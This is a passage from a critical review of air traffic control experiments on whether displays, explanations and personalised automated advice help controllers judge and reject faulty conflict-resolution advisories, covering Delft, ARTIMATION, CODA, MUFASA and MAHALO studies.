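The linked group rejected nearly twice as many pieces of wrong advice, but the difference was not significant. Even with links, people accepted most of the wrong advice. The article also reports a high rate of correct diagnosis in complex traffic but few rejections.

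The main explanation is a simulator rule that prevented participants from controlling an aircraft until it received an advisory. From then on they could turn it or change its speed, whether they accepted the advice, rejected it or let it expire. Ten of the sixteen participants treated the advisories largely as a way to take control. They inspected diagrams from the start of a run, looked for problems and planned their own solutions. When an advisory gave them control of an aircraft, they dismissed the window and carried out their plan.

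Either button opened the aircraft for manual control, so participants could press "accept" without believing the advice was right. The accept button was above the reject button, which the researchers think may have encouraged people to press it. A participant could accept a wrong turn and replace it immediately. The log would then show a miss, even if the participant knew exactly which aircraft was misplaced.

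The other six participants used the buttons as intended, inspecting the advice before deciding whether to accept it. Only two of these six had links. The groups with and without links therefore differed in how they used the buttons as well as in what they could see, which makes their rejection rates even harder to compare.

Two people accepted every wrong advisory. One had no links and followed the intended procedure, so the simplest explanation is that this person did not see that the advice was wrong. The other had links and was among those trying to gain manual control, so this person may have pressed "accept" only out of habit.

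The scoring would have produced some gap even without this behaviour. A diagnosis could come at any point in a run, and each run contained three wrong advisories. Someone who accepted the first two, then found the misplaced aircraft and rejected the third would get a full score for diagnosis but only one out of three for rejections.

Rejecting a solution to a conflict also required more work than accepting it. After accepting one, participants had to give at least one instruction to put the aircraft back on course, but after rejecting one they needed at least two, because they first had to solve the conflict themselves.

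Rejections showed no more clearly than acceptances whether participants knew of a fault, because they could also reject advice out of preference, general distrust or a wish to be in control. In the thesis, participants rejected 17 of 160 correct advisories. Some wanted a wider margin, and some rejected a correct turn and then gave almost the same instruction themselves. Bijsterbosch also reports that participants who encountered a sensor fault in their first runs became hesitant about later advice, even when the data were correct.

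Participants answered all 256 advisories in the measured runs within 30 seconds, so none expired. The experiment therefore did not show what happens under management by exception when the controller is too busy to object.

### More insight, less compliance

The researchers saw a broader dilemma in this behaviour. A display that shows all the safe actions helps people judge a piece of advice, but it also shows them alternatives, and they may find more reasons to do something else as they understand the situation better.

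The instructions participants chose give some support to this idea. The linked group gave 39 instructions that changed only speed, compared with 24 in the other group, and fewer that changed heading. The researchers think the links helped people see solutions other than the advised one. Some participants in the linked group were frustrated because they had found a better solution that involved an aircraft they were not allowed to control. They sometimes worked around this by temporarily steering an aircraft they did control into the conflict zone of a distant one, which created a new conflict to solve later.

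This is weak evidence for the dilemma, though. The numbers of instructions varied greatly between individuals, and Bijsterbosch found no significant difference between the groups in the number of speed changes. More importantly, both groups had the solution space diagram, so comparing them can show what the links added but not whether seeing the safe actions made people less willing to accept advice. Testing that would require a group with the advisories and an ordinary radar picture. People might want manual control just as much without the diagram, especially people who had volunteered for an air traffic experiment and had little else to do.

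How much the dilemma matters depends on why a controller disagrees with the advice. If the controller replaces a sound turn with another sound turn, the traffic is still safe, but the software has saved no work. The software may also have planned later instructions around the turn it proposed. If the advice ignores a storm, the control centre wants the controller to disagree.

With a position fault, a controller can reject the wrong advice and still send the aircraft toward a loss of separation. A controller who dislikes the proposed heading may pick another clear area from the same diagram that is also part of the false gap. The log would record this as a rejection of wrong advice. To avoid the error, the controller has to diagnose the fault or check the radar picture. A system designed to increase compliance would make matters worse when the advice is wrong, and a display that merely encourages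 controllers to find their own solutions would not necessarily help.

The researchers suggest matching advice more closely to what the person would have done, which might reduce disagreement but would not reveal bad data. A display could also show why the software chose one safe action over the others. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* describes such a display for rerouting flights, to which the designers added the constraints that guide the path-planning algorithm. A controller who can see those constraints can at least tell whether they disagree with the software's priorities or with its picture of the traffic.

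### How much weight the result can bear

The improvement in diagnosis was found with eight people per group, in one of two tests, one for each level of traffic. A standard correction for two tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the article's p-value of 0.046 does not meet. In the thesis, a p-value of 0.022 meets this threshold, and under a common stepwise correction 0.027 is then significant too. But the thesis probably includes the article's data, so it cannot be treated as a replication.

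The researchers compared the groups on many other measures too. Response times, inspections and diagnoses alone required ten comparisons. If the links had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

The researchers had predicted that links would improve diagnosis and would help more in complex traffic, so the diagnosis result was not a chance find among unrelated measures. The mechanism is also straightforward, since the links show the connection a person needs to trace a misplaced zone. However, the researchers had also predicted faster answers and fewer inspections, and the significant differences on those measures went the other way.

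The researchers told participants that position errors could occur, and two of the ten training runs contained a fault. Participants also knew from their experience with the diagram that an error along the track would change it differently from one across it. They did not know how many aircraft would be affected or what the error would be, but they knew roughly what to look for. Vicente and Rasmussen developed ecological design for events that nobody had foreseen, whereas the participants in this experiment had practised finding the fault.

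The faults were also easier to see than they might be in service. Bijsterbosch had found in preliminary work that people could hardly notice a position error at long range. The experiment therefore used conflicts that had already developed, with less than a minute until the loss of separation. This makes sense for comparing two displays, because neither will look better if nobody can see the fault. But the experiment does not show whether the links would help a controller find the fault several minutes earlier, when a correction would be easier.

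Both groups had the same warnings, practice and visible faults, so these alone do not explain why one group did better. But they probably made the success rates higher than they would be on an ordinary shift, as did the frequency of faults. Six of the 16 advisories each person judged were wrong. In the thesis, participants rejected 30% of the wrong advice and 11% of the right advice, so 63% of rejections were of wrong advice. If only one advisory in 200 were wrong and people rejected advice at the same rates, only about 1.4% of rejections would be of wrong advice, and a control centre could not use them to find faulty sensors. The centre would learn more if controllers said which aircraft was shown in the wrong place.

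The measure of diagnosis may miss faults that participants identified but did not mention, particularly while they were busy with another aircraft. The links could also have affected what people said, because highlighting an aircraft makes it easier to name. Requiring participants to explain the error as well as name the right aircraft reduces this problem, since highlighting an aircraft does not reveal that its position lags. The researchers do not say that the person who judged the comments was unaware of which display each participant had used.

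The effect of testing students and staff instead of controllers is harder to judge. They knew the diagram far better than most controllers would, but lacked controllers' habits of checking traffic on radar. In Klomp's experiments, novices relied on a related display to find solutions, whereas experts mostly used it to check their own plans. Controllers might therefore notice a contradiction between the diagram and the radar sooner, or look at the diagram too rarely to notice it.

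### Learning with the display and working without it

If people can use the diagram to understand why advice is wrong, practising with it might also teach them to reason about traffic without it. A Delft training experiment tested part of this idea. Borst, Visser and colleagues described the experiment in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection* (2016) and *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (2019).

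Sixteen aerospace students learned to recognise five kinds of conflict and the best way to solve each. For example, when two aircraft were on crossing paths at different speeds, the rule was to turn the slower one behind the faster one. Half the students also had the solution space diagram, which shows that the rule works because there is more clear space on that side. They trained on two half-days with a day in between. Before the final test, the researchers took the diagram away and let the students practise with an ordinary radar display.

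The test consisted of five short scenes with three aircraft each. In two of them, the third aircraft blocked the standard solution, so the students had to find another. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, which left seven people per group in the analysis.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised or solved conflicts, and nobody lost separation in these scenes. The most encouraging result for the diagram came from a perpendicular crossing where the standard solution did not work. Three of the seven students trained without the diagram chose the wrong solution, compared with one of the seven trained with it. In the head-on conflict, which also required an unusual solution, one student in each group chose the wrong one. Two students trained with the diagram misidentified that conflict, while nobody in the other group did.

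The groups differed more in how they reasoned. Two evaluators who did not know which students had trained with the diagram transcribed what the students said and did, then classified each attempt using Rasmussen's levels. Knowledge-based reasoning appeared in 4 of 35 attempts by students trained without the diagram and in 11 of 35 by those trained with it. The latter considered whether a turn would cause another conflict or take the aircraft far from its exit point, while the other students more often stopped once they had found a rule. The 2019 article reports no significance test for this difference, and nobody checked the classifications separately.

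Aircraft also flew shorter detours when students had trained with the diagram. The difference was significant in four of the five kinds of conflict, although only the result for overtaking aircraft would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests. The detours were shorter partly because these students turned aircraft back on course sooner. Students in the other group sometimes did not turn them back before the 90-second scene ended.

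Turning aircraft back early was also the clearest sign of dependence on the display. During training, students had used the diagram to steer aircraft just outside a conflict zone and to choose when it was safe to turn them back. They kept this habit after losing the information it relied on. In the scene where one aircraft would reach the crossing well after the other, they sometimes turned aircraft back too early and needed further corrections to avoid the original conflict. They also gave significantly more instructions after solving the conflict in that scene (p = 0.036), and their detours were no shorter.

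The two accounts emphasise different aspects of the same behaviour. In 2016, Borst and colleagues expected the diagram to speed up learning and reduce the number of instructions. They found a tendency towards slower, more reflective decisions, and asked whether this was desirable in a job that values decisiveness. In 2019, Borst and colleagues said they had hypothesised deeper reasoning and slower responses. The later account is more informative because it analyses the reasoning in detail and adds the length of the detours. But the team had already published results that fit these hypotheses, so the later account provides weaker support for them than a new experiment would.

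Two days is too short to tell whether the slower decisions would disappear with practice. In earlier process-control studies that lasted six months, some students developed a good understanding of the plant from an ecological display, while others learned only how to respond to it. Borst and colleagues conclude that users need training that makes them think about why the display looks as it does.

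The students solved conflicts with accurate data and no automated advice, so the experiment did not test whether learning with the diagram helps people find a false position or question a bad advisory. It is more relevant to display failures. Controllers trained with the display may still think through the traffic more thoroughly when it fails, but they may also keep leaving margins as small as the display allowed.

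## Heat-map explanations of conflict solutions tested with EEG

A solution space diagram shows which headings and speeds are safe, even when no software is giving advice. A display can instead explain the software's advice by showing which solutions it tried and how they turned out. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested this kind of explanation with 21 experts and students in Toulouse. An EEG workload index was lower when participants had the explanation, but the experts preferred to see the solution alone. The article describes no deliberately wrong solution, so it provides no evidence on whether the explanation helps people detect faults.

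### A search by trial and selection

The software found its solutions with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each candidate solution is a full set of flight paths for the aircraft in the conflict, some altered and some not. The algorithm scores a candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are, and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best candidates, and some weaker ones so that the search doesn't narrow too early. It makes new candidates by combining parts of existing ones (crossover) or changing one at random (mutation).

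For example, one candidate might turn aircraft A left early, and another might turn aircraft B right late. Crossover could produce a candidate with both turns, and mutation could then delay A's turn by a minute. After many rounds, the software proposes the best candidate it has found, which may not be the best possible. A controller would learn little from following the steps, because the winner is just the candidate that scored highest of those the algorithm tried.

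### What the algorithm tried and what the rules allow

The plain display, called BlackBox, drew the proposed paths and numbered the instructions in the order the controller should give them. It also showed the smallest distance that would remain between the aircraft. The heat map added coloured areas, which the software made by blurring each candidate path into a band and adding the bands together. Green marked altered paths that kept the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, 2 more than the usual minimum, and red marked those that brought them closer. The boundary between green and red showed controllers how long they could delay a turn.

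The result looks much like an ecological display, but the colours have a different meaning.

| | Heat map | Solution space diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the marked areas | Candidates the algorithm tried | Aircraft positions and velocities, and the separation minimum |
| Meaning of an unmarked area | The algorithm tried few or no paths there, or the designers filtered them out | None of the constraints in the calculation rules it out |
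| Assumption about other aircraft | They may also turn, as they do in each candidate | They keep their course and speed |
| Manoeuvres covered | Paths with one or more turns, at different times | One change of heading or speed, made now |

The third row can mislead a controller who reads the areas one at a time. Suppose A and B will conflict only if both fly straight. Flying straight is then safe for each aircraft in the candidates where the other turns, so both straight paths are partly green. A controller who chose a green path for each aircraft could end up with the original conflict. Cartocci and colleagues explain that where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass if the other changes its path enough. The controller has to remember that condition and work out which change would satisfy it.

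Unlike the basic solution space diagram, the heat map can show turns at different times and solutions that move several aircraft. It would also come close to showing the real limits if the algorithm tried enough evenly spread paths, but a genetic algorithm concentrates its attempts around paths that have already scored well.

Each display would therefore help with different faults. A heat map could reveal that the algorithm had hardly tried turning one of the aircraft, or that the proposed path ran through a red area. It would help much less with a false position, because the algorithm would test every candidate against that position and the map could colour an unsafe path green. The solution space diagram uses the same false data, but its misplaced conflict zone at least does not line up with the neighbour's radar position. On the heat map, an area starts at the aircraft that would fly through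 it and does not point to the neighbour that makes it unsafe.

The heat map also explains only part of the algorithm's choice. It shows that some paths are safe, but not how the software weighed a longer path against an extra instruction. Hurter, Degas and colleagues give an example in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), an earlier account of the experiment. One aircraft on the map could either continue or turn left, and they write that the left turn was "most probably" less efficient. If the designers have to guess why the software preferred one safe path to another, a controller would have to guess as well.

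### One conflict at a time

The experiment was part of ARTIMATION, a European project on explaining AI in air traffic management. The tests took place in July–October 2022, according to the project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The 11 experts had an average age of 41 and 15 years of operational experience. Seven were instructors at the aviation school ENAC, and four were former controllers now working in research or training. The 10 students had an average age of 22 and were about to leave for their first control centres.

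According to Hurter and colleagues, participants first watched a 45-second video of the traffic. They then saw the solution for up to a minute, though they could move on after 30 seconds. Next, they drew the solution they themselves would give and answered questions about the one they had seen. A third display, which showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, does not appear in the later article.

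Each person used every display, and the researchers varied the order. Cartocci and colleagues treated the first conflict with each display as a warm-up and analysed only the second, so their EEG comparison uses one short scenario per display for each person.

### The EEG and questionnaire results

The workload index was the usual ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha, recorded with an eight-electrode headset. A second EEG index, the difference in alpha power between the right and left sides of the forehead, was meant to measure acceptance. It comes from emotion research, in which left-side activity accompanies a tendency to approach something.

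| Measure | Heat map compared with plain solution | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload index | Lower (p = 0.034) | No clear difference (p = 0.454) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected effect on own work performance | No clear difference (p = 0.620) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| EEG acceptance index | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.070) | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.094) |

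None of the measures gave clear evidence that the heat map affected experts and students differently, but with groups of 11 and 10, the study could easily have missed such a difference.

The test statistic for workload was $F(1,19)=5.22$. The article's sums of squares allow an estimate of the average difference $d$ between the displays. With two displays and 21 people, the sum of squares for the display (0.313) is about $21d^2/2$, so

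$$d\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.313}{21}}\approx 0.17.$$

People's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.68, four times as much. The change between displays also varied a good deal from person to person. If those changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants had a higher workload index with the heat map. The average effect may be real, but it poorly predicts how a particular controller would respond.

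The evidence for the heat map's two significant effects is also fairly weak. If the heat map had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 across four measures would be about 19%. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets. Cartocci and colleagues call their findings exploratory because the sample was small. Six of the researchers also list an affiliation with BrainSigns, the company behind some of the earlier EEG studies, though they declare no commercial conflict of interest.

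### Which display did people prefer?

The small rise in willingness to use the tool conflicts with the 2024 account. Both articles combine ratings of whether people wanted to use the tool in future and how much they liked its interface. Cartocci and colleagues report that the heat map scored significantly higher, whereas Hurter and colleagues report that the plain solution did (p = 0.033).

The third display cannot explain the reversal, because adding it to the analysis could change the p-value but not which of the other two displays had the higher average. People answered these questions once for each display, and both articles describe the same 11 experts and 10 students. One of the analyses may have left some people out or mixed up the labels. The project has published its data, so other researchers could check. Until someone does, the questionnaire is not good evidence that the heat map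 made people more willing to use the tool.

In interviews, 17 of the 21 participants preferred the solution shown without an explanation, which fits the earlier account better. All 11 experts told Hurter and colleagues that they preferred it, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Six of the ten students chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the sequence of pictures.

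The experts found the plain solution easier to understand and quicker to use, and it resembled tools they knew. Controllers worried that the heat map would clutter the radar screen and cover important information. They also feared cognitive tunnelling, in which someone becomes so absorbed in one display that they stop following everything else. Cartocci and colleagues list tunnelling among the concerns about the heat map, while Hurter and colleagues link it mainly to the sequence of pictures and to explanations in general.

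Students liked the heat map's colours and the freedom to find their own solution. Some participants noted that it let them consider things the algorithm might not account for, such as turbulence. One found a coloured area easier to remember than a number of degrees. But participants said the map took longer to read in complex conflicts. Most thought software was unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft and more useful with three or more, so they most wanted help in the situations where the map was hardest to use.

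### Less effort or less checking

A display can lower an EEG index and still be unwelcome, because the index was measured on a different task from the one the experts discussed in interviews. Participants had one conflict to consider and no pilots to answer. The screen showed either the moving traffic or the proposed solution, so the heat map could not cover a live aircraft when someone needed to see it. The experts who objected to clutter and lost time were thinking about a whole sector, and they could be right even if the map made a single conflict easier to understand.

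Experts probably also favoured the plain display because it was like what they already used, as Hurter and colleagues suggest. On the acceptance index, however, experts tended to score higher for the sequence of pictures than for the plain solution they said they preferred (p = 0.088). Hurter and colleagues argue similarly that the EEG captured an immediate reaction, before the experts considered how the display would work in practice. It is at least as likely that the index does not measure whether a controller accepts a tool. The difference was not significant, and a measure that conflicts with stated preferences needs support from evidence of behaviour.

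The fall in workload is just as hard to interpret. With the heat map, participants may not have needed to project each path in their heads, which would leave them more capacity for other traffic. Or they may have seen that the proposed path was green and stopped checking. Either could lower the index. Controllers warned that people who trusted such tools might carry out suggestions without checking them. Yet most also said they would need more time to analyse and double-check solutions that came with explanations, which would increase their workload. If they did not double-check in the experiment, that could be one reason the index fell.

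Measures of speed, accuracy or errors could have helped to decide between these explanations, but Cartocci and colleagues had none. Participants drew their own solutions, but neither article reports an analysis of the drawings. Participants also stated whether they agreed with the software's solution, and experts agreed less often than students. This does not show that experts had detected errors in the solutions, because some would have spread the changes over several flights to avoid delaying one too much, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft.

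A test of whether people can catch wrong solutions would need more than one kind of error. The heat map should help people reject a proposed path that runs through a red area, but it might make them more likely to accept an unsafe path that a false aircraft position had turned green. An experiment that included only the first kind of error would make the display look safer than it is.

Another risk is that a persuasive heat map could lead someone to abandon a correct solution when the software is wrong. In the interviews, students in particular said that a solution different from their own made them doubt themselves, which is useful when the software is right.

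### When controllers want an explanation

Hurter and colleagues advise against giving explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They recommend using them in training, in reviewing unexpected behaviour afterwards, and in developing the software. This would let controllers learn what the algorithm takes into account before they depend on it. But such general knowledge would not help them notice when a faulty sensor is giving the algorithm a wrong input.

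Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked when explanations are worth having. According to Cartocci and colleagues' summary of the findings, controllers benefit most from explanations when they have to document a decision or when they disagree with the software's advice. When the advice matches what they expected, an explanation is often unnecessary and may overload them.

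Giving explanations only on request is a sensible way to save time, but a controller who wrongly agrees with bad advice has no reason to ask for one. Explanations on request can therefore help a controller who is already suspicious to diagnose a fault, but they do little to help controllers detect one.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, asked controllers about explanations while designing CODA, a digital assistant for routine tasks. CODA might handle a change of transponder code or assign a standard arrival route, but it leaves conflict detection and resolution to the controller. In one mode, it proposes to take over a task and waits for approval. In another, called management by exception, it takes over the task unless the controller refuses in time.

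The researchers held workshops at ENAC in November 2023, July 2024 and October 2024. In total, eight expert instructors, three student controllers and two engineering students took part. They first discussed which tasks they would hand over, and later criticised successive versions of the display. The researchers took notes, grouped the comments into themes and turned these into design requirements.

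The participants did not ask for richer or more frequent explanations. They wanted short ones at the moment a task changed hands, with further detail available on request and away from the main traffic picture. Veyrié and colleagues designed these explanations to answer five practical questions:

- What has changed?
- Which flight or task does it affect?
- Why is it happening now?
- What will happen if the controller does nothing?
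- What can the controller still do about it?

Most of these answers help a controller keep track of who is doing what. The answer to "why now?" might be that the software expects heavy traffic and many tasks. That explains why the assistant offered to assign an arrival route, but it doesn't show whether the assistant chose the right one. Controllers also asked for a symbol beside any value that CODA had changed, which would be more useful for diagnosis because they could later tell the assistant's entries from their own.

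The controllers also said that the five seconds the prototype gave them to refuse was much too short. They suggested 10 seconds or, better still, 15, and wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. This request came from the third workshop, which had only two controllers, so the exact figures are weak evidence. The complaint is plausible, though, because a single radio call can take five seconds.

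The workshops recorded what instructors and students at one school thought they would need, but did not measure what helped them. The team that designed CODA also led the discussions and interpreted the comments. The assistant handles only routine tasks, so controllers might want more explanation for a turn that keeps two aircraft apart.

One participant explained the reluctance to study the assistant's output by saying, "You don't want to lose time by checking." Not having to spend time checking is a reasonable condition for using an assistant on a routine task with small consequences. But a control centre that relies on controllers to catch errors in conflict solutions has to give them time to check, even if this uses up some of the time the software saves.

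## Advice that imitates the controller's own style

Controllers would have less to think about if software proposed what they already planned to do. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft (Westin, 2017), defines conformance as the degree to which software's apparent way of solving problems matches the individual controller's. Two European projects, MUFASA and MAHALO, tested whether controllers respond better to matching advice. Controllers accepted matching advice more often in MUFASA, but MAHALO's results were mixed. Neither project deliberately included unsafe advice, so their results can't show whether a familiar style makes controllers better or worse at catching errors.

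### Several safe answers to one conflict

Suppose aircraft A and B are the same type, fly at the same speed and will meet at a right angle. A controller can keep them apart by turning A behind B, B behind A, B in front of A, or both slightly. Many controllers like to turn one aircraft behind the other because this takes a single instruction and needs little monitoring afterwards. Others prefer two small turns, which split the detour between the aircraft. Software that minimises fuel or distance may recommend a different solution from either, and a controller may then reject its advice even though nothing is wrong with it.

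Earlier designers tried to build tools around strategies that controllers have in common. One such tool was CORA, a conflict-resolution assistant from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. These tools will still disappoint controllers who don't share the common strategy, so Westin proposed matching the advice to the individual controller. This makes sense only if controllers differ from one another, because otherwise one tool would suit everyone, and if each is consistent enough from day to day to have a style to imitate.

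### MUFASA: replaying controllers' own solutions

No software could reliably imitate an individual controller, so the MUFASA researchers used recordings. Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average of only 2.5 years' experience. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a tower.

In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts without advice, using a simplified solution space diagram that showed the safe headings at an aircraft's current speed. In the fourth week, they did the same job with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's solutions to the same conflicts, which differed in the aircraft, kind of instruction or direction used.

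The researchers disguised the repetition by showing each of four basic scenes in four orientations, with new names for the entry and exit points. Rotating a scene changes how it looks but keeps the angles and distances between aircraft, so the same solutions still work. Each scene lasted two minutes at four times normal speed, and controllers had to attend to other aircraft too. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

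Each advisory appeared on the diagram with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The results cover 512 advisories, 32 per person.

| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 0.005 |
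| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 | 0.001 |
| Average time to answer | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 0.007 |

Westin tested advisories under both management by consent and management by exception and found no difference between the two, probably because controllers seldom let an advisory expire.

The difference in acceptance is substantial, but personal style may not explain all of it. A solution that most controllers favour will be shown more often as a controller's own than as a colleague's different solution. Suppose that 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict one way and 4 another way, and that everybody accepts the popular solution 80% of the time and the unpopular one 50% of the time. Controllers would then accept 72.5% of their own solutions and 57.5% of their colleagues', even though nobody preferred their own style.

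Real solutions were more varied than that. For one of the conflicts, the 16 controllers produced 20 different solutions in 64 attempts, even when Westin ignored the exact size of a turn or speed change. The most common accounted for only 23%. The popularity effect was therefore probably weaker than in the example, but the conflicts still favoured some solutions over others. To separate popularity from personal style, one could compare responses to the same solution from controllers who had produced it and controllers who had not.

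### Why controllers refused their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 advisories that replayed solutions they had chosen three weeks earlier. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections, which is still about a quarter.

The obvious explanation is that they were inconsistent, but the refusal rate is a poor measure of that. Suppose controllers accepted every advisory that matched what they would do today, and 56.6% of the others, which is how often they accepted a colleague's solution. If $s$ is the share of replays that still matched, then

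$$s+0.566(1-s)=0.75,\qquad s\approx 0.42.$$

On those assumptions, more than half the replays no longer matched the controller's preference. At the other extreme, every replay could still have matched, and controllers could have refused a quarter of them because they disliked taking advice, whether from a machine or a person.

Westin counted how often people solved a repeated conflict in the same way. They were generally consistent in broad choices, such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of or behind another, or whether to instruct one aircraft or both. They were inconsistent about whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A system that copies a controller's broad choices may therefore work, but one that copies exact turns may not, because the controller might not repeat them.

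A small follow-up with five experienced Swedish controllers tested whether it mattered if advice was labelled as coming from a human controller or from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so there were almost no refusals to analyse. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Pressing "accept" is therefore an imperfect sign of agreement, as it was in the Delft experiment where participants used the button to gain control of aircraft.

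In another follow-up, nine Swedish trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not. The researchers had recorded the trainees' solutions on the simplified diagram but also tested them on the full one, which shows safe speeds as well as headings. Trainees tended to change speed more often with the full diagram, so their recorded solutions may no longer have represented their style. A control centre that changed its display might therefore also have to retrain a personalised adviser.

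### MAHALO: personal, group and optimal advice

MAHALO extended the idea by building advisers with machine learning and varying how much explanation they gave. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two people because of faulty data. These controllers were far more experienced than those at Shannon, averaging 21 years in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

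Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenes, six times each). Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The agent gave three kinds of advice.

- **Personal advice** was meant to match the individual controller's usual solution.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. It took images of the solution space diagram as input and selected an aircraft and a range of headings.
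- **Optimal advice** came from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. It aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour and did not use the controllers' choices.

Six attempts at each conflict were too few to train a reliable network for each person, so the researchers built the personal advice by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions. The experiment tested how controllers reacted to advice designed to be personal, but it did not test a machine that had learned their style. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks trained on individual novices predicted their choices better than networks trained on the whole group, especially for consistent novices.

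The explanation also had three levels. Controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a solution space diagram, or both with a text giving the reasoning and the software's target distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation in each of two conflicts.

| Site and crossing angle | Agreement with the advice | Other differences |
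|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Highest for optimal advice | Controllers altered the planned separation least with optimal advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No clear overall difference between kinds of advice | Workload ratings tended to be lowest with personal advice |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Higher for personal and optimal advice than for group advice | Controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice |
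| Sweden, 134 degrees | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimal advice | Controllers altered the planned separation most with optimal advice |

Personal advice was among the favourites in both Swedish conflicts, but controllers preferred optimal advice to it in one of the Italian ones. In that conflict, they also rated the optimal advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. The imitation seems to have failed there, so the result is weak evidence against matching advice to the person. In the three conflicts where agreement clearly differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated as most like their own. However, they gave both ratings at the same time, and people who like a solution may be more willing to say they would have chosen it.

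"Optimal" advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scene and aimed for a separation of roughly 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers may have been reacting to the timing or the size of the margin, and not to whether the software had used their choices.

### More explanation, but not more agreement

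The level of explanation had no clear overall effect. Where there was a tendency, responses became less favourable with more explanation, as with the experts who preferred a plain solution to a heat map. In the Italian conflict at 134 degrees, agreement with group advice rose with fuller explanations, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell.

Westin and colleagues found a possible reason in the distance each controller liked to leave between aircraft. They split the controllers at each site into two equal groups, according to how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimal advice. With fuller explanations, the group closer to the advice generally responded just as well or better, while the group further from it generally responded less well. In the Swedish conflict at 134 degrees, with the fullest explanation, the further group typically changed the separation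 by 3.2 miles and the closer group by 1.1.

This makes sense because the explanation showed controllers exactly what separation to expect, so those who wanted a different one could see that they disagreed. The evidence is limited, though, because the groups had only seven or nine people and the researchers looked at this split after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four site-and-conflict combinations give 84 possible comparisons, and about four would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Eleven did, although one was in the opposite direction.

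Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with, and may reduce the need for explanation. The official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, makes more cautious claims that fit the results better. It describes the effect of personalisation as "not in a uniform direction" and reports no strong effect of explanation.

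### Accepting sound advice and catching wrong advice

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper on MAHALO, includes a table that sorts AI by how well it matches the controller and how well it explains itself. In the table, AI that matches the controller is "doing the right thing", and AI that doesn't is "doing a strange thing". The table has no category for advice that looks familiar but is wrong.

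None of the experiments measured how often controllers would reject wrong advice, whether it came from a colleague or matched their own style. All the advice in MUFASA was safe, and participants knew it would solve the conflict, so every rejection was a false alarm in signal detection terms. Controllers rejected 43% of the advice from a colleague and 25% of the advice in their own style. MAHALO compared personal, group and optimal advice without deliberately making any of it unsafe, and CORDIS discusses poor advice only as a thought experiment.

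Westin's thesis lists several arguments that earlier researchers made about tools modelled on controllers' strategies. One in favour is that controllers would more easily notice when such a tool had failed, presumably because odd advice would stand out. But the tool would also make the same mistakes as the controller, according to one argument against it.

Advice that imitates a controller's style can make errors in the input data harder to notice. Suppose the software has learned that a controller usually turns the slower aircraft behind the faster one. If the faster aircraft's reported position is several miles off, the software will propose the usual turn, but at an angle that suits the wrong position. The advice looks like the controller's own work, so its style gives the controller no reason to check the position. The software could also learn a bad habit from the controller, such as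 overlooking climbing traffic, and then it could not act as an independent check on that controller.

Controllers accepted their own solutions in 4.4 seconds on average and colleagues' solutions in 5.0. They may have checked familiar advice less, or understood it sooner and checked it just as well. The effect of traffic is more worrying, because controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones, nearly the same difference as between their own and colleagues' solutions. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice when short of time. If so, a high acceptance rate can reflect haste as easily as good judgement. Westin also warns that personalised systems can raise trust and acceptance regardless of their reliability.

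An experiment could test this by recording each controller's usual turn in a conflict, then replaying the conflict with a third aircraft positioned to make that turn unsafe. Some participants would receive their own turn as advice, and others would receive an equally unsafe turn in a colleague's style. The researchers would not be able to promise participants that all advice was safe.

### The cost of refusing sound advice

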